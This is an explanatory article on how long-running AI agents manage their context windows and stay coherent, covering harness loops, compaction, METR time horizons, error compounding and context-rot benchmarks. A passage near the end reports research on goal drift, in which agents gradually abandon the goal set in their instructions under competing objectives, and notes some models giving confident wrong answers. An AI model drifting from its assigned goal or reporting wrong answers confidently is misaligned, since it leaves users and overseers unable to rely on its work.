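# How long-running AI agents stay coherent, and what million-token context windows change

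## How an AI agent works and why its context fills up

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model calls a tool, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. Agents fix bugs in programs, search the web and write reports on what they find, fill in forms, and update customer records. Some of this work takes a few minutes, but developers now build models for much longer runs. The AI company Anthropic advertises its Fable 5 model for tasks that last days in a 2026 product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

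Runs of that length are difficult partly because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that works for hours produces far more than that. At every step, the software around the model has to choose which part of the accumulated record to give it. If the software chooses badly, the agent may lose track of what the user asked for or repeat work it did an hour earlier.

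### Tokens, context and the context window

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and a long word splits into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* says a token is about four characters for Gemini models, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Three quarters of a word per token is a fair rule of thumb. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly that conversion to estimate *The Great Gatsby* at 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at 753,000. The exact count depends on the text and how the model splits it.

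The context is everything the model receives at one step: instructions, conversation, tool results and the model's own earlier output. The context window is the most tokens the model accepts at one step. Belcak and colleagues point out that this limit can come from the model itself or from how a provider has set up the service, so one model may have different windows in different products. The website AI Toolbox reports a window of 32,000 tokens for users of Google's Gemini app without a paid AI plan, and one million for subscribers to the two most expensive plans.

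The context window usually has to hold the model's answer as well as its input, so a harness must leave room for the answer. A model may also be unable to make good use of all the input its window can hold, because performance tends to fall as the input grows, even when the task gets no harder. Researchers call this effect context rot.

### One turn of the loop

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that runs the loop. It assembles the context, sends it to the model, and carries out the tool calls the model returns. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering article about the company's hosted agent service, the harness is one of three parts. The others are a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where the agent can run code and edit files, and a session, which is a log of everything that has happened in the run.

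Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a software test fails and to fix the fault. The harness puts together the first context, which contains the system instructions (standing directions from the developer, which come before anything the user writes), a description of each available tool, and the user's request. It then sends this context to the model.

The model then produces tokens, typically some reasoning followed by a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here the call might contain a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot execute the command, so the harness extracts the call from the model's output and runs it in the sandbox. It appends the call and its result, including any error message, to the context, then sends the whole context to the model again. The input now includes the list of files, and the model's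 next call opens one of them. The harness runs that call, appends the file's text, and sends everything again. This continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

This requires very little software. Belcak and colleagues ran most of their software experiments with mini-swe-agent, a released harness that gives the model a single tool, the Bash command line, and allows one command per step. After each command, the harness appends the printed output and the return code, which shows whether the command succeeded. A run ends when the agent submits its proposed change to the code. Researchers call this pattern a ReAct loop, from "reasoning" and "acting", and more elaborate agents mostly add to it.

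The model keeps no memory between steps. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are the same at step 300 as at step 1, and each step starts only from the tokens in the context. An agent at step 40 can use a file it opened at step 5 because the harness has sent the file's text again at every step since. If the harness left the file out at step 40, the model would have to open it again or guess at its contents.

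This can make it easier for engineers to recover from crashes. In Anthropic's service, the harness writes every event to a session log stored outside it. When a harness crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The model's state doesn't have to be recovered separately, because all of it was in the text.

The same design separates the log from the context, which a simple harness treats as one. The log, or trajectory, is the full record of the agent's actions and their results, and its size is limited only by disk space. The context is what the model receives at the current step, and it has a fixed maximum size. In mini-swe-agent's default mode the two are practically identical because the harness removes nothing during a run, which works well until the log is longer than the context window.

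### What fills the context, and how fast

An agent's context may hold system instructions, tool descriptions, user messages, tool calls, tool results, and the model's earlier answers and, if the harness keeps it, its reasoning. These grow at different rates. The instructions and tool descriptions go in at the start and stay roughly the same size. The user of an agent that works alone may write two or three messages in an afternoon. The model's output grows with every step, but a tool call is often only a line long.

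Tool results usually fill the context fastest. A command of a dozen tokens can return a thousand-line file, which at ten tokens a line adds 10,000 tokens in one step. Web pages and the logs of failed tests can be just as long. The proportions depend on the task, and a model that reasons at length before every action may add nearly as many tokens itself. Anthropic gives old tool results and blocks of reasoning as its examples of what a harness can trim from a crowded context, which suggests that they take up much of the space.

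Suppose an agent adds 3,000 tokens to its context at each step, counting its reasoning, the tool call and the result. After 300 steps it has added 900,000 tokens. A window of 200,000 tokens, which was common in 2025, overflows at about step 67. A window of one million holds the whole run, with room for at most 33 more steps, because the instructions and tool descriptions also take up space. In real runs the steps vary more in size, and a single command that prints an enormous file can add as many tokens as twenty ordinary steps.

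Most of the tasks on which researchers test agents are far smaller than this. Belcak and colleagues recorded the largest context in each run when the harness kept the full history. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, the median was 32,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The longest runs reached 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5, which is its entire context window, and 173,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the medians were 27,000 for Opus 4.5 and 17,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the longest runs reached about 130,000 for both. Context therefore fills up mainly in the longest runs, and we may learn rather little from typical benchmark tasks about an agent that works all day. Context size also depends on the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol needed little more than half as much as Opus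 4.5 for the median software problem.

Sending the history again at every step also makes the model process the same text many times. In the example, each step's input contains everything the earlier steps added, so the model processes a total of 3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 299), or about 135 million tokens, even though the history is only 900,000 tokens long. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples it.

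Prompt caching makes this affordable. The provider stores the computation it has done on the beginning of a context and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. For Claude Fable 5.2, for example, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

Cached tokens still take up as much of the context window as any others, and the model's answer depends on the text in the same way as before. Caching also gives the harness a reason to leave old history alone. If the harness changes something near the start of the context, the provider can't reuse the stored computation for anything after that point and has to process it again. Trimming the context is therefore worthwhile only if the tokens saved outweigh the cached computation lost.

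### From two thousand tokens to a million

For some years, developers responded to full windows by making them bigger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, too small for even the first step of the example above. In February 2024, Google announced a window of one million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at first for a limited group of testers.

Context windows did not grow steadily after that. According to a table from ScriptByAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted 1,047,576 tokens, while its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, accepted only 400,000. GPT-5.2 still had a 400,000-token window when it launched in December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, but OpenAI was back above a million by the time it released GPT-5.5 in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 200,000-token window.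 Early in 2026, Anthropic made a million-token window standard on two models and dropped its surcharge on long inputs, according to its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. An Anthropic help page from later that year, after the release of Opus 4.7, still listed 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages of text, as the standard window for all its other models.

By November 2026, million-token context windows had become ordinary. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one for each of the company's four current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for routine jobs such as sorting and labelling text. Each model can write up to 128,000 tokens in one answer.

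*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer documentation, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and the remaining 128,000 for output. The 300-step example would fit with 22,000 tokens to spare, enough for about seven more steps. OpenAI has since released a newer frontier model, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the software directory TrustList lists the same limits for GPT-6.2 Astra.

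*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's newest model on 18 November. The model's context window holds one million tokens, counting input and output together, according to Google's technical documentation as reported in NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. A standard response can run to 64,000 tokens, or longer if the user lets the model work in the background.

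All three developers have settled on context windows of about the size that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached in early 2024. Since then, more models have gained windows of this size, including cheap ones. An agent that adds 3,000 tokens per step will still fill one in about 330 steps, and a task that lasts days may need many more steps.

### Choosing what goes in

The alternative to a larger window is to be more selective about what goes into it. Deciding this at each step of a run is called context engineering. It overlaps with prompt writing, but a person writes a prompt before the run starts, whereas most of a long-running agent's context consists of files, error messages, search results and abandoned attempts that nobody wrote to serve as a prompt. Software has to sort through this material hundreds of times without human supervision. Unlike training, which changes the model's weights and so its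 behaviour in every later run, context engineering changes only the model's input.

Developers and researchers disagree about how selective to be with what goes into the context window. Google Cloud's *Long context*, a guide for users of Gemini models, recommends starting by putting all the tokens into the window, and says older methods of filtering and shortening still help in certain cases. Belcak and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that agents can do most long tasks with a small context if the harness manages it carefully. The disagreement may come partly from the kind of work in question. Somebody with a fixed pile of documents and one question knows at the outset how much there is to read, and including everything is a sensible default if it fits. An agent's material arrives as it works, and may keep arriving indefinitely.

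When the history outgrows what the model can hold or use, the harness has to select what the model sees, and it may remove something the model needs later. It can replace old history with a summary, which is called compaction, or delete old results. Either way, it acts before anyone knows what the rest of the task will require, and Anthropic warns that it is hard to tell which tokens later steps will need. An error message that looks irrelevant at step 50 may explain the failure at step 200. The user's request not to touch a certain folder takes up perhaps ten tokens out of hundreds of thousands, but the model needs to see it when a step could affect that folder.

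## What it means for an agent to stay coherent, and why it stops

An agent stays coherent if its actions over a whole run fit the goal, the user's instructions, and what it has already done and learned. We can't judge this from a single step, because deleting a folder may be sensible at step 10 but disastrous at step 200, after the agent has saved its results there. A harness that chooses the context badly makes such mistakes more likely, but agents also make them when everything they need is in the context.

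### Coherence, recall and capability

Recall is the ability to find a fact in the context. Suppose an agent has to convert forty files to a new format and has finished twelve. When the user asks which ones, it lists all twelve correctly, but then it converts the third file again. It can recall what it has done, but it isn't acting on that information. Another agent might remember none of the files but still convert all forty in order by reading a checklist on disk before each step.

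Coherence also differs from capability in the narrow sense of being able to do one step. An agent may be able to write any function in a program and still write two that don't fit together. Running time is an even weaker guide to coherence. An agent that starts a long computation and checks it once an hour runs for a day but makes only 24 easy decisions. Another may make 300 decisions in forty minutes, each of which depends on the ones before.

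Agents do fail in the way the first example describes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In one, web agents completed 40 to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history, although the necessary information was still in the context. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops, and less often because they couldn't retrieve a fact. In another, coding agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed. Context rot may have contributed to both results.

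Staying coherent is difficult partly because an agent's history records what was true at many moments. If a household robot opened a microwave at step 4 and closed it at step 9, both facts are in the context, and the model must work out that only the second still holds. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls one result of getting this wrong "belief trapping", in which the agent keeps acting but makes no progress towards the goal.

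Their remedy is a harness called PoS, in which the model keeps an explicit description of the current state of the world and lists of what it still has to find out and do. A checker looks for contradictions in each update, such as a microwave that is both open and closed. If the same items stay unresolved while the agent stalls or loops, the harness restricts its next action, for example by forbidding the move it keeps repeating. PoS beat every alternative on four benchmarks with each of three models. Its largest relative gains over the best alternative were 23% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 38% on a diagnosis benchmark. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that agents given the full history were failing to work out the current state of the world.

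### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known figure for how long agents can work comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time humans took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

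An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says it is not the length of time the agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may never have worked for two hours.

The horizon is still related to coherence, because METR doesn't count a set of separate small jobs as a long task. By its definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. But an agent can fail such a task either because it loses coherence or because one step is too hard for it, and the success rate doesn't distinguish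 between the two.

METR's original tasks can no longer measure the most recent models reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long these take humans, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

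METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the measurements include tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on work that needs judgment. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

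Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Even within software, tasks that take humans longer aren't always harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

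Agents score lower on real work than on METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show that METR's chart is badly misleading about what agents can do. I think that conclusion is too strong, because different people chose the two sets of tasks and timed them in different ways. But METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

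### How small errors add up

The simplest account of why long tasks fail needs only one number. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then

success over n steps = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 300-step task only 5% of the time. If it gets 99.9% of its steps right, it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time and the 300-step task 74% of the time.

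Solving the formula for task length, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can complete tasks of ln(s)/ln(p) steps at a given success rate s. For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. The paper argues that progress on short benchmarks can therefore seem to be slowing while the length of task that models can complete still grows exponentially.

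One mistake usually doesn't ruin everything, because an agent can notice and fix it. For example, a coding agent that makes a typing error sees a failed test and corrects the code. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of them, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, so it behaves like an agent with a per-step success rate of p = 0.999.

This is somewhat generous to the agent, because repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong, and some slips, such as sending an email by mistake, can't be repaired at all. The agent also has to notice the slip. Tests often reveal errors in code, but nothing will alert the agent if it bases a paragraph of a report on a misread table.

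### Whether the risk stays constant

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length by the minutes a human would need instead of by steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work, if it hasn't failed yet, is the same throughout the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and METR's 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

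If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but the measured rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

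Less than a year later, in February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard for AI agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data based on the Weibull distribution, where the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). Here λ sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If the success rate on a task is 50%, the constant-hazard model predicts 25% on a task twice as long. A k of 0.6 gives 35%, and the human value gives 41%.

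Success rates can fall more slowly than a single constant hazard predicts even if the hazard is constant within every task, because some tasks are harder than others. A slow decline therefore doesn't by itself show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 8 hours on the rest. It completes 58% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would complete 34% of two-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. Instead it completes 45% and 36%, because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. OpenAI's research tasks show the same slow decline. Squaring the 46% success rate at two to four hours gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%.

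Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that it can't be ruled out using curves of the kind that METR and the Weibull analysis use. However precisely we measure these curves, they are always compatible with a hazard that rises within a task, so they can't show that it falls.

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, which offers a way round the problem. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises, the agent is more likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success. Zhao compared how often pairs of runs both succeeded with the success rate on longer tasks. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard for any model.

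In METR's earlier data release, comparisons between runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In the later release, the same comparison was possible for five frontier models and suggested a rising hazard for three. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs from that release, and only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers, the results suggested a rising hazard for none of ten frontier models.

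Reading these results as evidence about coherence also assumes that a two-hour task is a one-hour task that continues for another hour, but METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Longer tasks may instead contain harder steps, so that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. METR also reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were mostly independent accidents, far more tasks would have mixed results. I would therefore use the half-life as a rough guide to how success falls with task length, not as evidence about what happens in hour six of a run.

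### Errors that lead to more errors

To observe directly what happens during a run, Sinha and colleagues ran controlled experiments with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, and adds it to a running total. In the first experiments, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

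All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no more knowledge on turn 50 than on turn 1. Accuracy on individual turns also fell during the run, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't simply the result of carrying earlier mistakes forward.

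The growing context might have been making the task harder, or the model might have been responding to its own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, which kept the length of the history fixed.

Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the past answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. A language model is trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes may be another mistake. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered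 their accuracy.

Models that reason before answering did much better. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes models try to succeed at the task more than to produce a likely continuation. They also note that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers while reasoning. In models without reasoning, deleting old history also reduced the effect, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

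Current frontier agents generally reason before they act, so they may suffer much less from self-conditioning than these results suggest, but I wouldn't assume they are immune. Thinking afresh works for a sum because the model can ignore its earlier answers and add the numbers again. An agent that has written a faulty module and built five others on top of it can't set the mistake aside so easily, because the other modules now depend on it.

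### Steps or tokens

A longer run has more steps and more text, and either could make an agent less coherent. If the text is the cause, shortening the context should help. Mittal (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study of nine models and 10,664 trajectories.

Three of its tasks supply a sequence of operations for the model to carry out. In the first, it keeps track of several account balances. In the second, it follows a variable through a series of assignments, with distractions in between. In the third, it applies edits to a short piece of text in order. Mittal ran these with 2 to 32 operations under three conditions:

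- In the natural condition, the model receives one operation per turn and sees the whole history.
- In the compressed condition, it receives the same operations over the same number of turns, but sees only a carried-forward state and the most recent part of the history.
- In the padded condition, it receives all the operations at once in a single turn.

Success fell as tasks got longer in all three conditions, but was always highest in the natural condition. Each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success changed by −0.44 in the natural condition, −0.69 in the compressed one and −0.40 in the padded one. For a model that succeeds half the time, doubling the number of operations reduces success to about 39%, 33% and 40% respectively. The decline was significantly steeper in the compressed condition than in the natural one (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). The decline in the padded condition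 was statistically indistinguishable from that in the natural one, though success was lower from the start. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that cutting away history can do more harm than good. The compressed condition both shortens the context and removes information that the model may have needed. The padded condition hardly tests length, because the same operations take up about the same space in one message as in several. The 32 short operations also probably add up to little text by the standards of a real agent. So the study doesn't show whether context length matters in a run of 500,000 tokens. A direct test would keep the steps and the useful information fixed and add tens of thousands of tokens of irrelevant material.

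In the fourth task, the model follows a hidden chain by calling a tool, and each call reveals where to look next. Here the decline was dramatic:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

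Mittal describes success as following the pⁿ law, which was the best of three candidate curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The strongest models on this task don't follow it. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, so the law predicts 76% at 16, but the actual rate was 13%. Formatting errors may explain why performance got worse during the run. In 21% of all trajectories, the model produced at least one output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs. The success rates are rough, since they are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests each comes from about 15 runs.

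Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long trajectories to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence of a rising hazard. That inference depends on how the steps were scored. If a step counts as wrong whenever its result is wrong, one early mistake makes all the later steps wrong too, and average accuracy falls even if the risk of a new mistake stays constant. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update separately.

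The study's projections to longer tasks are even less reliable. From an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and no single per-step accuracy could produce both projections. This may be because the projections average over models and tasks with very different reliability, which would flatten the curve, as the mixture of easy and hard tasks did above.

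None of the nine models is a 2026 frontier model, and several date from 2024, so the table is weak evidence of how far today's agents can get. The natural and compressed conditions are more useful, because they show that shortening the context can make an agent less coherent if it needed the missing text to keep its work consistent.

### Breakdowns and drift in longer runs

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests much longer runs. The agent manages a simulated vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered.

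Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these breakdowns and when the context filled up. Running out of space is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the contents of the context may already have become confusing by then. The models they tested are long out of date. Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2, which scores agents on their bank balance after a simulated year.

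An agent can also remain competent but gradually stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested this by giving agents a goal in the system instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives in their environment. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue earlier patterns of behaviour as the context lengthened. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent repeats its habits instead of its mistakes.

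*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, defines incoherence differently. It runs a model many times on the same task and splits the error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always makes the same mistake scores zero, and one whose mistakes vary unpredictably scores close to one. Across the tasks and frontier models in the study, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, but not all.

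This measure can differ from the everyday sense of coherence. If an agent forgot the user's goal at step 200 of every run and always replaced it with the same wrong one, its errors would have no variance and it would count as perfectly coherent. Finding that kind of failure requires comparing the agent's actions with what the user asked for.

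## How much of a million-token window a model can use

A model with a million-token window can accept a million tokens but may not use them all well. Its usable context is the length up to which it does a given task about as well as on short input. That length varies by task and depends on how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026 with a window of about a million tokens, is a good example. In one test, the model has to find one of eight similar passages in a long conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an online survey, collected OpenAI's scores for conversations of different lengths:

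| Length in tokens | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 97.3% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 91.4% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 97.2% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 90.5% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 86.0% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 79.3% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 57.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |

GPT-5.4's usable context on this task was about 64,000 tokens if we accept a drop of ten percentage points from its score on the shortest conversations, and about 256,000 if we accept a drop of twenty. Both are less than half of the model's window. Newer models do far better on the same test, but on harder tests they still get worse as the context gets longer.

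### Why length can hurt

Language models use a calculation called attention to determine how much each token in the context affects the next one they produce. The model gives every token a score for relevance, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token i has the score sᵢ, its weight among n tokens is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Even an irrelevant token gets a weight above zero, which leaves less for the others. This effect is known as attention dilution. In a toy example with invented scores, one relevant token scores 10 and every other token scores 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the relevant token gets as much weight as 22,000 irrelevant ones. Among 10,000 tokens it gets 69% of the weight, but among 1,000,000 it gets only about 2%. To get 69% again, it would need to score about 14.6, because having 100 times as many tokens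 raises the required score by ln(100), or about 4.6.

A real model repeats this calculation many times across its layers, and some of these calculations may pick out a relevant token much more sharply than the example assumes. The necessary lead also grows only with the logarithm of the context length, so training can teach a model to compensate. Dilution might cause a model that works well at 10,000 tokens to fail at a million, but it won't necessarily do so.

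Similar passages draw attention away from the relevant one even in a short context. If seven other tokens each score one point below the relevant token, its attention weight is 1/(1 + 7e⁻¹), or 28%, with no other text present. Longer contexts tend to contain more of these near matches.

Models also get little training in using very long inputs. Few documents run to a million tokens, and even *War and Peace* is only about three-quarters that long. In most long documents, the last few pages are enough to predict the next word fairly well, so a model can train on a whole novel without learning much about how to use a detail from 600,000 tokens earlier. Training on long examples also takes a lot of computation, which for standard attention grows with the square of the length.

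The position of information in the input can also matter. "Lost in the Middle" (Nelson Liu et al., 2023) reported that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle. Those models are now obsolete, and later results on position are mixed.

### From one hidden fact to every line

The simplest test of long context, called needle in a haystack, hides one fact in a long text and asks the model about it. Models scored almost perfectly on the standard version by 2025, but Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that the question and the hidden fact usually share words, so the model may only have to match them. A harder version, NoLiMa, removes this shortcut by asking, for example, which character has been to Helsinki when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know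 that the museum is in Helsinki, so a wrong answer may reflect a gap in its knowledge rather than a failure to use the context.

A harder test hides several similar items. GPT-5.4's scores above come from a test of this kind, MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution). For example, a long conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rain, each answered with a different poem, among hundreds of other requests. At the end, the user asks for the third poem about rain, word for word. The model has to find the poems about rain and also work out which one came third.

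The score is the average similarity between the model's text and the correct text. A partly correct answer earns partial credit, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that the model found the right poem 76% of the time. A score "at a million tokens" can include shorter conversations. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, the million-token group covers conversations of 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens.

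GraphWalks requires the model to combine information from many places. It fills the context with links between items that have random-looking names. In the breadth-first search task, if the links were A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E, the model might be asked which items are exactly two steps from A. It would have to find the links from A to B and C before it could look for the links from those two to D. An easier version asks only for an item's parents, meaning everything that links directly to it, so the parents of D are B and C. The F1 score falls if the model misses correct items or includes wrong ones.

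The hardest questions, such as how many of a thousand customer complaints concern late deliveries, depend on almost every line, and missing one can make the answer wrong. Some tests, such as OOLONG-Pairs, use questions about pairs of lines, and a thousand lines make 499,500 pairs.

These harder tests are worse at measuring context rot. Chroma notes that a longer GraphWalks problem contains a larger graph, which makes the task itself harder. A lower score at a million tokens therefore doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the longer input and how much to the harder task.

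### What happens when only the length changes

In July 2025, Chroma, which makes a database for retrieving text, tried to separate the effect of input length from the effect of task difficulty. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. In the main experiments, it kept the question and the hidden fact the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and one of the hidden facts was that the classmate had advised writing every week. Chroma used eight input lengths and placed the fact at eleven positions.

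Performance fell as the input grew, although the task stayed the same, and wording made a large difference. Chroma wrote eight versions of each hidden fact, some worded more like the question than others. With short inputs, the better models did well even on the less similar versions. Performance on these versions fell faster as the input grew, so a model may miss a connection in a long text that it would make in a short one.

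Chroma also added distractors, which are statements that resemble the answer but don't answer the question, such as writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered performance and four lowered it further, and the differences between distractors grew as the input got longer. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often responded that they couldn't find an answer, while OpenAI's models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. A confident wrong answer is probably worse for an agent that relies on it, because the agent has no sign that it should look again.

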